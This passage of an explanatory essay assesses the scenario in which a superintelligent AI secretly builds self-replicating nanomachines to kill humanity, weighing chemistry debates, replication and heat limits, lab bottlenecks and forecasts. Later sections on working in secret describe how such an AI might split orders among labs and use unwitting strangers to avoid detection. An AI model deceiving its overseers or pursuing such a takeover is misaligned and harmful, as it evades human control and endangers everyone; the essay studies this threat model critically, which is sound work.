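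Cautious assumptions can also mislead when someone reuses them for a different purpose. To be safe, Drexler assumed that a single radiation strike would disable a machine. Freitas then used this assumption to calculate how fast replicators could consume all life on Earth, so most of his machines' mass was shielding. He concluded that machines a thousandth of a millimetre across, running on sunlight and air, could black out the sky in less than three days. He thought this was the fastest possible rate, but with less shielding the machines might copy themselves faster. Yudkowsky and Soares now call his figure a middling estimate, and say the true limit might be three hours or thirty days.

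### Doing without human industry

An AI that killed everyone with an ordinary weapon would soon run short of electricity and spare parts for its computers, because nobody would be left to run the power stations and factories. An AI that wanted to keep operating would therefore have a reason to keep people alive until it could replace them.

With nanotechnology, an AI could build its own industry, which a disease or a stock of bombs would not let it do. The If Anyone Builds It supplement describes replicators that take their materials from the air, as trees do, and combine into larger structures such as power plants. The AI might not need to attack people, since they could die as a side effect when it used up the Earth's resources.

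Yudkowsky also uses nanotechnology to show how capable a helpful AI would have to be. He believes that the first developers of a safe AGI would have to use it to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one. His example of a big enough task is sending nanomachines to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI. He doesn't recommend this, and says it slightly overstates the power required. But an AI that could destroy the GPUs could also carry out something like the lethal scenario, which is part of why he thinks that building only weaker systems wouldn't avoid the danger.

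### Algae and ribosomes

In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares begin with living things instead of diamondoid. Algae are microscopic, solar-powered factories that copy themselves, fantastical as that may sound, and many strains double in number in less than a day. The ribosome is their example of something that may sound even less likely, a general-purpose factory that builds whatever its instructions describe. It can make an enormous variety of proteins and lead indirectly to other materials. Bone, for example, is partly mineral, and the body uses proteins to put the minerals in place.

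They then argue that engineers could do much better than biology, just as aircraft can carry far more than birds. Evolution has to build on existing designs, and each change normally has to be useful by itself. If an improvement needs five genes together, and each is present in a tenth of the population, only one animal in 100,000 will have all five, so the combination has almost no chance of spreading. A molecular arm that places individual atoms would also be useless until it was complete, so evolution would be unlikely to produce one even if it were fairly easy to design.

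This explains why the absence of such arms in nature is only weak evidence that they can't work, but it isn't evidence that they can. Algae prove that small machines can copy themselves using sunlight, which supports part of step 5. Ribosomes prove that molecular machines can follow instructions, which supports step 3. Neither proves that protein machines can build hard replicators, or that an AI could design a self-copying machine from scratch. Bone gives step 4 some support, but making bone is very different from placing atoms one at a time.

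The supplement's replicators can still be made of materials such as iron or diamond and can still kill almost everyone simultaneously, but the scenario now has a different place in the argument. Self-copying machines were in the second item of Yudkowsky's 2022 list, whereas the 2025 book analyzes them only in its supplement and tells a takeover story in which the AI has no general ability to build things atom by atom. Yudkowsky and Soares say humanity would lose to a superintelligence even without such technology. They are no less confident about the technology itself, since they think a superintelligence would most likely find something at least as powerful.

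Starting with algae makes the case easier to defend, because algae exist, whereas a reader may doubt that a diamondoid bacterium could. The hard part is now justifying the step from algae to a machine that could replace human industry.

### Eighty doublings

Suppose the first replicator weighs a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium. To reach a million tonnes, which is a trillion grams, the total mass has to grow by a factor of 10²⁴. Since 2⁸⁰ is about 1.2 × 10²⁴, this takes about 80 doublings, or 80 days at one doubling a day.

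For most of that time there would be very little to see. The machines would weigh about a gram in total after 40 days and about a tonne after 60. Destroying 99.9% of them would set them back by only ten days, so people would have to notice them early or destroy an even larger share.

Drexler made a similar calculation in 1986, which Freitas and Merkle (2004) reprint in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. He assumed that a replicator would contain a billion atoms and could place a million atoms per second, so it would take 1,000 seconds to copy itself. A single replicator working alone would make 36 copies in ten hours. But since each copy would also make copies, there would be more than 68 billion replicators by the end of that time.

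The same 80 doublings take very different amounts of time at the rates these sources give:

| What is doubling | Time per doubling | Time for 80 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Many strains of algae | 10 to 20 hours | 33 to 67 days |
| A fast strain of algae | just over 2 hours | about 7 days |
| Production systems in *Nanosystems* | under 2.8 hours | under 9.3 days |
| Replicators in the 2025 supplement | 1 hour | 3.3 days |
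| Drexler's 1986 replicator | 1,000 seconds | 22 hours |

The final mass hardly affects the answer, since a thousand times as much takes only ten more doublings. The answer depends mainly on how long each doubling takes and whether the doubling can continue. In good conditions, bacteria copy themselves about as fast as Drexler's replicator, but they don't keep doubling, because they run out of food and other organisms eat them. The calculation holds only if Yudkowsky's machines could get everything they need from air and sunlight and survive whatever they met outdoors.

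### Where the objections apply

The main objections apply to different steps. The named researchers gave their views to GiveWell.

| Step | Objection |
|---|---|
| 1. Designing the proteins | Predicting a protein's shape isn't the same as designing a working machine. |
| 2. Getting them made | A company may refuse the order, or a helper may become suspicious. |
| 3. First machines | Newly designed parts may not assemble or follow instructions as natural ones do. |
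| 4. Better machines | The physicist Richard Jones doubts that soft machines can lead to hard ones. Another physicist, Philip Moriarty, thinks the method would work with only a limited range of materials. |
| 5. Replication and attack | Replicators may run short of materials or energy. Jones and the scientist Adam Marblestone consider a grey goo catastrophe distant and perhaps unlikely. |

A review by the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast such manufacturing systems would eventually run or how many errors they would make. This casts doubt on the doubling times for artificial machines, though it doesn't refute any of the steps.

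Another objection is that the AI would need many slow experiments. This could delay steps 1 to 4, giving people more time to notice, without making any of them impossible. A further objection is that an AI wouldn't need nanotechnology at all. This isn't an argument against any of the five steps, but it makes them less important.

If only step 4 failed, the AI would still have protein machines. It might try to make these copy themselves, as algae do, without moving to harder materials. But they would share many of the weaknesses of living things, and it is much less clear that they could replace human industry. The scenario therefore depends most heavily on step 4, the move from soft machines to hard ones.

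## Whether self-replicating molecular machines can be built

The step from soft machines to hard ones raises three separate questions: whether the laws of physics allow hard machines that copy themselves, whether such machines would greatly outperform living cells, and whether there is a workable way to build the first one. A tunnel under the Atlantic would break no law of physics and would be faster than any ferry, but nobody knows how to dig it. Drexler and the laboratory scientists can both be right, because he calculated what could exist and how well it would work, while they have found out how hard it is to build.

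Algae copy themselves, so everyone agrees that some self-replicating molecular machines are possible. People disagree about whether it is possible to build ones that work without water, use materials like diamond, and can make many things besides themselves.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known attack on Drexler came from Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, a family of hollow carbon molecules. In his 2001 Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, Smalley wrote that people would "never" see Drexler's tiny robots.

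Smalley pictured a robot whose fingers pick up atoms and put them in place. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat for enough of them to fit around the spot where a bond is forming. Atoms also tend to bond to whatever touches them, so a finger might not be able to release the atom it holds.

Drexler answered in an open letter. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains that letter and three more between the two men. Drexler said he had never proposed such fingers. He wanted to position whole reactive molecules. The atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours as it moves, so nothing has to hold them individually. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, do precise chemistry without fingers, and so do ribosomes.

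Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he thought Drexler's machines would then have to work in water. He argued that enzymes work only in water, so they can't make anything that is unstable there. Living things make bone and wood, but not steel, copper, aluminium or silicon crystals. If Drexler's machines worked without water, he argued, they would need a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries.

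Drexler replied that his nanofactories would contain no enzymes. In a flask, molecules drift about and collide with everything around them, which causes many unwanted reactions. In a nanofactory, conveyors and mechanical arms would bring together only the molecules meant to react. He claimed that with suitable molecules the machinery could do this about a million times a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers would change the conditions or make something else.

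Smalley argued that when a robot arm pushes two molecules together, they will react, but usually not as intended, because the intended reaction requires many atoms to move along the right path at once. An enzyme guides the atoms by surrounding them. He compared using a robot arm to pushing a boy and a girl together and expecting them to fall in love. He had seen no convincing argument that an arm could reliably perform more than a very short list of reactions.

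Drexler was right about the fingers, because Smalley had attacked a design that Drexler hadn't proposed. Smalley's point that only a short list of reactions would work is stronger, though a short list might be enough. Ribosomes make an enormous variety of proteins by repeatedly forming the same kind of link. But the list has to include reactions that build a hard material, and in 2003 Drexler had only calculations to support the reactions he chose.

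Smalley ended by treating Drexler's lack of a working strategy as a sign that the idea couldn't work. But a machine can be possible before anyone knows how to build it. Drexler's outline was still to start with soft machines and use them to build better ones, and he called for a coordinated engineering effort to turn it into designs.

### Machinery that suits its surroundings

Richard Jones, a physicist who doubts that soft machines can lead to hard ones, argues that soft, water-based machinery suits the nanoscale better than rigid machinery. At that scale, heat makes every molecule shake violently, and surfaces that touch tend to stick. Cells use both the shaking and the sticking. Their parts drift until they meet the right partner, and many proteins work by changing shape when they bind another molecule. A rigid gear would have to withstand the shaking without benefiting from it.

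Another critic has gone through the proposed alternatives to living cells and found a problem with each:

- If the inside of the machine is dry, its parts will clump together.
- If it is a vacuum, gas will leak in whenever the machine takes in raw materials, and pumping it out will use too much energy.
- If it is full of water, the fragments needed to build diamond will be so reactive that they destroy any enzymes nearby.
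- If the machine builds with a metal such as aluminium, each new layer will turn into oxide in air or water.
- If it has a diamond shell, it can't remove carbon atoms from the shell at ordinary temperatures, so it is hard to see how it could open up to release a copy.

The critic adds that a rigid arm can't detect whether a reaction has happened, whereas an enzyme changes shape when the reaction happens. An arm with a flexible, enzyme-like tip could detect it, but the tip would shake too much for precise placement. A replicator would still need enzymes to get energy and make its ingredients, so the arms would be a redundant addition to an ordinary cell.

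One reply was that the critic changes only one feature of the cell at a time, while a designer could change several at once. For instance, a machine that received power through its wall as electricity or movement wouldn't need fuel molecules floating inside. Wet and dry machines could also divide the work, with the wet ones multiplying quickly and the dry ones making products that need hard materials.

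These replies show that the listed objections don't prove such machines are impossible. But the replies are much vaguer than the objections, since nobody in the exchange described a complete machine that avoids all the problems at once. The critic's weakest argument is that some organism would probably already have any simple, useful improvement on cells. That depends on how thoroughly evolution has explored possible designs, which is also the main issue in a dispute about proteins.

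### Why flesh is weaker than diamond

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the If Anyone Builds It supplement that cells are weak because evolution could hardly have built them any other way. A protein folds into its working shape mainly through forces that they compare to static cling. They estimate that these forces are at least ten times, and perhaps hundreds or thousands of times, weaker than the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond.

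They think this weakness helped proteins evolve. A random change to one part of a loosely folded protein often produces a slightly different protein that still works. The same sort of change to a structure with strong bonds throughout would less often produce anything useful. Even a mutation that improves reproduction by 3% has only about a 6% chance of becoming established, and then takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000.

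Their best evidence that evolution misses good designs is the wheel. Freely rotating wheels seem to have evolved only three times, always as molecular motors. They are clearly useful to living things, since one of the three helps supply nearly every cell with energy. But a wheel and its bearing are useless without each other. This is a good answer to the claim that life would already have tried every simple improvement.

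Yudkowsky had been making a cruder version of the argument for about 15 years, including after a TED talk. He said that weak van der Waals forces hold proteins together "rather than covalent bonds". In a covalent bond, two atoms share electrons. Van der Waals forces are faint attractions between atoms that happen to be close together. In 2023 a physicist pointed out that his claim is wrong. A protein is a long chain whose links are all covalent bonds. Weaker forces hold the folds in place, but much of the hold comes from hydrogen bonds, which are generally stronger than van der Waals forces. In some proteins, covalent bonds between sulphur atoms also lock the folds together.

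Yudkowsky answered that a material breaks at its weakest point, so steel beams joined with sticky tape are only as strong as the tape. He agreed to retire one version of the claim, because wood gets its strength from covalent bonds. He also accepted that the individual bonds in the mineral part of bone are as strong as those in diamond, but he thought bone was weaker mainly because its structure is irregular and full of fault lines.

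A protein engineer who joined the discussion thought the picture of static cling was false but useful, and expected a protein-like molecule held in shape entirely by covalent bonds to work at a wider range of temperatures and in liquids other than water. An organic chemist was more critical of the tape comparison. Many weak bonds in a row can hold more firmly than one covalent bond, so a long strand of collagen, the protein in tendons, will snap before it pulls out of its fibre.

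The critic was right about the chemistry, but the correction does little to weaken Yudkowsky's conclusion that tougher machines than cells are possible. A more serious problem is that toughness isn't always an advantage. An enzyme can release a molecule easily because weak forces hold the two together, whereas a tool that holds its cargo with a covalent bond has to break that bond every time it lets go. Diamond is also brittle, and a hammer blow can shatter it.

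Hard machines would probably do some jobs better than cells, but not others. The supplement describes an artificial red blood cell that Freitas designed in 1998. This diamond or sapphire-like tank, one thousandth of a millimetre across, would hold gas at 1,000 times atmospheric pressure and deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells. Someone with such cells could hold their breath for about four hours. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the exact design might not work, but it shows what strong materials could do for storage. A replicator also has to take in many kinds of molecules, rearrange them and release them, and the materials in cells are better suited to that work.

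### Putting down two carbon atoms

The most direct attempt to build a nanofactory was the Nanofactory Collaboration, a group led by Freitas and Merkle that began in the early 2000s. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, who simulates materials at this scale, investigated its history in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023). The group planned to achieve mechanosynthesis (making chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting molecules), then build complex structures, run many tools at once, and finally make a nanofactory. It hoped to finish all but the last step by 2023.

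In one paper, the group examined a tool for adding two carbon atoms to a diamond surface. It was a small cage of carbon atoms, with two germanium atoms at its corners that held the carbon pair. The tool had to come down, let the pair bond to the surface, and go back up without the pair.

In the simulations, lowering the tool was easy because the carbon pair released about 3 electronvolts (a unit suited to single chemical bonds) as it attached to the surface. Pulling the tool away again took about 5 electronvolts, which a machine could supply. But the pull could break the pair's bonds to either the surface or the tool, and breaking those to the surface took less energy, so the tool tended to come away with the pair still attached. A silicon version of the tool failed in every simulated run. The germanium version failed in four out of five, which the researchers considered good enough for a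 proof of concept but not for manufacturing.

In a more advanced simulation reported in a later paper, the germanium tool left the pair behind every time. titotal finds it odd that the atoms would always end up in the arrangement with more energy, but admits not knowing enough about how such simulations handle mechanical force to judge the claim. The two results differ so much that the simulations can't settle whether the tool works.

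A tool that succeeds one time in five and can't correct its mistakes has about a one in ten million chance of placing ten pairs of atoms in a row. Freitas estimates that the simplest self-copying machine would need about 70 million atoms. Placing them in pairs with one error per million placements would leave about 35 mistakes in each copy. Drexler's case therefore depends on his claim that mechanosynthesis could be as reliable as a computer, unless the machines can find and repair errors or work despite them.

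The tools would also interfere with one another. Two tools that touched tip to tip would tend to fuse. A tip that touched the side of another tool could pull off a hydrogen atom and become useless. A factory with many tools would have to keep them all apart.

Only one experimental team, Philip Moriarty's at the University of Nottingham, joined the project. Moriarty had criticised the proposals in detail in 2004, and his exchanges with Freitas led him to try the experiments himself. The team began work on diamond in 2008, but after ten months it had "no more than a few, poorly resolved" images of the surface. Without good images, it could not tell whether a tool had left anything there.

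The microscope scans the surface with a very fine tip, which often gets damaged. On silicon, the team could restore the tip with a pulse of voltage or by pressing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so they had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces were also much harder to prepare than silicon ones, which only need to be heated to about 1,200°C and cooled.

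Moriarty's team moved to silicon and had much more success. They made a tiny switch on the surface that they could operate by pushing it with the tip. This shows that mechanical force can control chemistry at particular places, as Drexler's proposal requires. But operating a switch falls far short of building something by adding atoms. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without anyone in it having placed carbon on diamond.

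One small team spent less than a year on a very difficult material, and the laws of physics didn't cause its failure. The result is weak evidence that nobody could ever do it, and better evidence that calculations can leave out the hardest part of a job. The theorists had compared many designs for the tool, but the experimenters couldn't see the surface clearly.

Moriarty told titotal that in 33 years of moving single atoms with scanning probe microscopes, nobody had built even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. The work began when IBM researchers spelled out the company's initials in xenon atoms. Since then, people had mostly pushed atoms across surfaces, which is much easier than picking them up and putting them down.

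After titotal's investigation, Yudkowsky said he had mostly stopped using the word "diamondoid", because it made people worry about the lack of a known way to build diamond by mechanosynthesis. He now preferred "covalently bonded" bacteria. The name is odd, since ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds, but dropping diamond is sensible. There are vastly more materials than diamond, and titotal also thinks that something self-replicating and more impressive than a bacterium is very likely possible. However, the existing calculations and designs are mostly for diamond-like materials, so they are less useful for predicting what an AI could build from other materials.

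### Machines made from DNA and other soft parts

Chemists have made more progress with flexible molecules. By 2023 they had built "nanocars", molecules with four ball-shaped wheels that roll across a surface when a microscope tip supplies electrons or an electric field. The fastest went 300 billionths of a metre in an hour. A British team had made a molecular arm that picks up another molecule, carries it to a new position and releases it. Chemists move the arm by changing the acidity of the liquid around it, not by direct mechanical force.

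DNA is the most promising material of this kind. In DNA origami, researchers choose a strand's sequence so that it folds into a particular shape, such as a cube, sphere or flask. One team used a DNA robot to target tumours in mice. DNA origami depends on the kind of weak, reversible bonding that makes proteins less tough than diamond.

These devices fit the start of Drexler's strategy quite well, since he wanted to begin with self-assembled machines in liquid. But none of them copies itself or builds anything out of a hard material. titotal doubts they would help much with the next stage, because a computer-controlled microscope can hold a tool much more steadily than a soft, wobbling molecule can. Changing what holds the tool also wouldn't stop two tools from sticking together.

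Soft molecular machines might compensate for imprecise positioning by working in large numbers. A test tube can contain billions of them, while a microscope works on one spot at a time. Living things already make bone, a hard material, without a rigid arm to position its parts. But a method that tolerates imprecise positioning is unlikely to be the atom-by-atom construction described in *Nanosystems*, and nobody has designed one that leads from DNA or proteins to a replicator made of hard materials.

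### Energy and waste heat

Suppose that someone did build a hard replicator. It would still need energy, and it would give off heat as it worked. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how quickly such machines could turn all living matter on Earth into copies of themselves. ("Ecophagy" means eating the environment.)

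He began by ignoring heat. He assumed that the simplest replicator could copy itself in about 100 seconds, and that enough replicators would start in different places that travel time would not matter. On those assumptions, they could convert the whole biosphere in about two hours.

Then he added the heat. He took Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of machines would release about 100 million joules. The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it gets warmer. Freitas calculated how warm the surface would have to become to radiate the machines' heat as well as the heat it receives from the Sun. The final doubling matters most, because half of all the machines appear during it. In his simple model the surface starts at about 8°C:

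| Average surface temperature | Final doubling at 100 million joules per kg | Final doubling at 0.1 million joules per kg |
|---|---|---|
| 12°C | about 19 months | about 14 hours |
| 27°C | nearly 4 months | about 3 hours |
| 47°C | about 6½ weeks | about 1 hour |
| 100°C | about 12 days | about 17 minutes |

Freitas concludes that replicators that warmed the planet by only 4°C would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster replicators would be easier to detect, and much faster ones would boil or burn the living matter they were meant to consume.

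The right-hand column assumes chemistry that wastes almost no energy. Drexler thinks this may be possible in theory, but Freitas knew of no design for it and expected early machines to do little better than enzymes. After billions of years of evolution, plants and other living things still use about 38 million joules per kilogram of carbon they capture.

McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, objected to Freitas's assumption that this heat would hold the replicators back by forcing them to work at higher temperatures. It is fair to question how close to the machines the heat would stay. But the energy would still have to leave the planet, and spreading it through the oceans or sending it into space would be an enormous task.

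Yudkowsky and Soares suggest two limits for the time needed to consume the biosphere, three hours and thirty days. On Freitas's figures, doing it in three hours would require the nearly waste-free chemistry. With ordinary chemistry, the last doubling alone would take more than five hours, even at a surface temperature of about 730°C. Taking thirty days would require an average temperature above 47°C.

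Yudkowsky and Soares also conflate two cases that Freitas treated separately. The airborne machines that could black out the sky would take their carbon from the air, not from living things. They would block the Sun after about two days, using only 0.2% of the carbon in the atmosphere. They would then be shading one another, so their growth would stop accelerating, and they would need another 72 days to use up the remaining carbon.

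The two-day figure is also uncertain. Freitas assumed that the machines could be made almost entirely from four elements in the air, but most of the designs he looked at couldn't be. He left out the time the machines would take to spread, which he estimated at about a month from a single starting point at ordinary wind speeds. But if the machines didn't need shields against ultraviolet light, his formula would give about 11 hours.

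Waste heat limits the ability of self-replicating machines to consume the whole biosphere, but it offers little protection against machines that only have to kill people. If a milligram of machines is enough to kill one person, and only one machine in a million reaches anyone, killing eight billion people would take eight million tonnes of machines. Building them would release about as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in five seconds.

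People would have a better chance of noticing the machines themselves. Eight million tonnes of Freitas's airborne machines would cover about 2% of the sky, and he thinks instruments could detect a 1% loss of sunlight. But at the growth rate he describes, coverage would go from 1% to 2% in about half an hour. Improved versions of the dust counters used in computer-chip factories might detect the machines much earlier, if they could tell replicators from ordinary dust and were already in the right places.

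Freitas was fairly optimistic because he expected the defenders to have nanotechnology too. In his plan, a million sites around the world would each release 88 kilograms of defensive machines, which would spread fine nets and sweep the atmosphere in about a day. If only an AI could build such machines, people would not have this defense.

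## How quickly an AI could develop them

Even if there is a workable path from soft machines to hard ones, Yudkowsky's scenario depends on how fast an AI could follow it. An AI that needed only a few weeks and help from one stranger with basic lab equipment might finish before anyone became suspicious. If it needed thirty years of laboratory work, people would have far more chances to notice, and the AI would probably pursue its goals another way.

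Many people object to a short timetable because they think intelligence can't replace experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI would have to run some experiments, but they don't expect this to slow it down much.

### Why calculation isn't enough

For about a century, physicists have known the equation that governs how atoms bond, and an AI could look it up. Solving it is much harder because electrons repel one another, so where each one is likely to be depends on where all the others are.

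If the space around a molecule is divided into a grid with ten points in each direction, the grid has 1,000 points. For one electron, a computer has to store 1,000 numbers, one for each point where the electron could be. For two electrons, it needs a number for every pair of points, which makes a million. For N electrons, it needs 1,000ᴺ numbers. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the ingredients of table salt, have 28 electrons between them, so the computer would need 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

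Scientists therefore use approximations. The most popular approach, density functional theory, tracks only the total density of electrons at each point and replaces the hardest part of the equation with an estimate. More accurate methods exist, but their cost rises faster as the molecule grows. Suppose that a supercomputer needs one minute to apply a simple method to 100 electrons:

| Electrons | Simple method (cost grows as N³) | More accurate method (cost grows as N⁴) |
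|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 17 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

The simple method can get a basic electrical property of a crystal wrong by a factor of two. The accurate method does much better, but in one comparison it was still off by 8% for diamond, which has a very simple structure.

Errors matter in mechanosynthesis too. Two simulations of the Nanofactory Collaboration's germanium tool gave different results for whether it would leave its carbon atoms on the surface. An entrepreneur who is trying to build molecular machines says that such simulations take days or weeks and still don't reliably predict what happens in his laboratory. He expects the work to take years of experiments, whoever does it.

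One reply is that an AI doesn't need exact answers. Nobody can calculate exactly how a large protein folds either, but AlphaFold predicts the shapes of many proteins well. It can do this because biologists spent decades measuring protein structures and storing them in a public database. No such database exists for tools that place carbon atoms, and creating one would require the experiments that the AI was supposed to skip.

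An AI could also choose designs that are easy to predict. Large, stiff parts that move slowly are unlikely to break or form bonds by accident, so calculations that take little computing power can describe them fairly well. This would help an AI more with designing the finished machine than with building the first one, which requires the reactions that are hardest to predict.

The entrepreneur compared the problem to guessing how many fingers he was holding behind his back, where a billion years of thought wouldn't help. His opponent imagined 10,000 of the smartest engineers thinking for a billion years, with a lot of computing power but no useful experiments, and gave them perhaps a 40% chance of working out how to build nanotechnology. The comparison with fingers understates what thinking could achieve, because published chemistry contains a lot of information about how molecules behave.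 But thinking can't extract facts that the published results don't contain, and some of those results are wrong.

### Why laboratories are slow

A program learning Go can play 100,000 games in a minute, as titotal points out, but experiments with real materials are far slower. People have to order parts, wait for them to arrive, prepare samples and maintain the equipment. When an experiment fails, someone has to find out why. In titotal's example, a colleague has been accidentally contaminating the samples, which no theory of chemistry would have predicted.

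AI could speed up some of this work. Moriarty, whose team tried for ten months to get clear images of diamond without success, suggests using machine learning to sort microscope images, improve the microscope's tip and position individual atoms. But somebody would still have to prepare the diamond.

*Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, illustrates the difficulty with a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel time to 12 minutes, but the shopper still spends an hour choosing groceries. The whole trip takes 72 minutes, which is only two and a half times as fast.

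The same arithmetic applies to nanotechnology. In 2023 titotal guessed that Drexler's kind of nanofactory was at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it ever came. Suppose that people would need exactly 60 years and that an AI's thinking takes no time at all. The time left depends on how much of the 60 years people would have spent on experiments:

| Share of the 60 years spent on experiments | Time left if experiments take as long as before | Time left if experiments take a tenth as long |
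|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 years | 3 years |
| 10% | 6 years | about 7 months |
| 1% | about 7 months | about 3 weeks |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The 60 years is also a guess. Hardly anyone works in the field, so a large effort might take much less time even without AI.

### How an AI could need fewer experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares's If Anyone Builds It lists ways a fast thinker could spend less time on experiments. It might realise that old data already contain the answer. It might replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones that run in parallel, or combine several tests and separate the results afterwards. It could ask a laboratory for a single bacterium with the genes to make many different drugs, instead of asking for the drugs themselves.

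An AI could also skip a test by preparing for every likely result. GPS engineers did something like this when they gave the satellites two clocks, one corrected for relativity and one not.

Another argument is that small machines work fast. Kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo inside cells, can take 200 steps per second, according to If Anyone Builds It. Machines that small could perform an enormous number of operations in a day. But an AI can't use a nanofactory to speed up the invention of the first nanofactory. It can use bacteria from the start, because biologists already know how to modify them, so the speed of small machines should help with the early, protein-based steps of the scenario. It is much less clear that bacteria would help with placing carbon atoms.

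Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project as an example of people removing bottlenecks as they go. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, the project finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and it mapped most of the genome in its last two years with better methods and equipment. This shows how fast a project can go once it has the right tools. But the whole project still took 13 years, and its scientists knew from the start that DNA could be read.

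Their other main example is Einstein's theory of gravity, which he completed in 1915. Astronomers didn't test it on new data until an eclipse in 1919, but careful physicists didn't need to wait for that test, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. That is a good point about discovering laws of nature, but nanotechnology's designers already know the laws and can't work out what those laws imply for a particular arrangement of thousands of atoms.

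Space probes are a closer comparison, since engineers get most of a probe right even though they can't easily repair or replace it after launch. Yudkowsky and Soares say engineers manage this by taking great care and by fitting probes with general-purpose instruments they can control from Earth. But engineers also test a probe's parts thoroughly on the ground, using materials they understand well, whereas the AI would be building its first machine from parts nobody had made before.

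These examples make it likely that a superintelligence would need fewer experiments than people would, perhaps far fewer. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude on If Anyone Builds It that designing nanotechnology is "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and that testing wouldn't have to take very long. They don't say how many experiments would remain or how long each would take, so it's unclear whether they mean weeks or years.

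### A guess of 50%

In a 2023 reply to titotal, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, agreed that ordinary human science probably wouldn't produce nanofactories in our lifetimes. He asked whether a million superintelligences could produce them in a few years.

Kokotajlo began with an empire of superintelligences that had a whole galaxy and a million years to work with. Both men agreed that it would almost certainly succeed if the machines were possible at all. Human research so far had clearly not been enough, so the necessary amount of thought, computing and experiment lay somewhere between what people had done and what the empire could do. Kokotajlo spread his guesses over many powers of ten. He thought a million superintelligences had a fair chance of doing enough, because they could do vastly more than people had done.

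| Question | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| Is a diamondoid nanofactory possible at all? | about 80% | 0 to 10% |
| Is a self-copying machine better than living things possible in any material? | about 95%, for one dramatically better | above 95%, but perhaps only slightly better |
| Would a million superintelligences build something like a nanofactory within a few years? | about 50%, and about 5% for a diamondoid one | probably not |

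Kokotajlo's 80% and 5% are compatible because he thought a diamondoid nanofactory was probably possible but expected an AI to succeed sooner with another material that was merely good enough. titotal gave diamondoid such low odds because every step has to work, and the tools already seemed likely to stick to one another and pick up stray hydrogen.

Another commenter pointed out that without stiff materials, parts drift about, each step sometimes fails, and the factory needs extra machinery for repair and recycling. Such a factory would be much closer to a living cell, and not necessarily easier to design.

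They also disagreed about what would hold the AI back. Kokotajlo thought a million superintelligences would easily come up with clever ideas, and was torn between experimental data and computing power as the main limit. titotal expected the main limit to be experiments.

Kokotajlo admitted that he had more or less made up his 50%, and suspected that titotal's numbers were made up too. His reasoning is still useful because it explains why a few failed human attempts are weak evidence about what a far larger effort could do. But experiments are harder to scale up than thinking. A million copies of an AI can think about a million designs at once, but they still have to share the available microscopes.

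### Working in secret

An AI that has to hide, titotal argues, would be slow whether or not it employs people. If it employs them in a laboratory, the work proceeds at human speed and takes more than a few years. If it does without them, it first needs a specialised automated laboratory, which people would have to build, and that would probably also take more than a few years.

Kokotajlo answered that people wouldn't slow the AI down so much if they only acted as its hands. He thought it might have an automated laboratory within a year, or a couple of years at most. But he was imagining an AI with an obedient nation working for it, and he said secrecy would probably make the job significantly harder. titotal asked whether anyone in this nation would warn the rest of the world. If the AI could control people's minds well enough to prevent that, he didn't see why it would need nanotechnology.

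Kokotajlo's 50% is therefore not an estimate for Yudkowsky's scenario, in which the AI works through strangers who don't know what they are making. By Kokotajlo's reasoning, the chance should be lower for a secret project.

The dilemma is weakest for the protein steps. Companies already make proteins to order, and some run robotic laboratories that customers control over the internet. An AI could divide its work among several of them so that nobody saw the whole plan. The move to hard materials would be much harder to hide, because it may require vacuum chambers, extremely low temperatures and specially prepared surfaces. The entrepreneur who is trying to build molecular machines says no laboratory could easily take on this work without years of preparation.

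Each experiment also makes the project harder to keep secret, because it adds an order, a delivery and perhaps a technician who wonders what it is for. Suppose that each experiment independently has a 1% chance of exposing the project. The chance of exposure would be about 10% after ten experiments and about 63% after 100. An AI that needed only ten experiments instead of 100 would therefore save time and be much harder to catch.

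A suspicious order only helps people catch such a project if someone follows it up. titotal thinks people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping it if they bothered to look. That condition is demanding, since OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity in its own systems until six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

### Dates that have passed

Some predicted dates for nanotechnology have already passed. titotal quotes Yudkowsky, who wrote in 1999 that Drexler's rough estimate in 1995 had been 2015. Yudkowsky suspected that progress had sped up since 1995 and guessed "no later than 2010".

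*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* says that Yudkowsky also expected nanotechnology to arrive suddenly and to cause human extinction by default. This was a large part of why the institute that became MIRI was founded, and it at first hoped to build a well-behaved superintelligence in time to manage the danger. Yudkowsky was about 20 in 1999. On his website, he now asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

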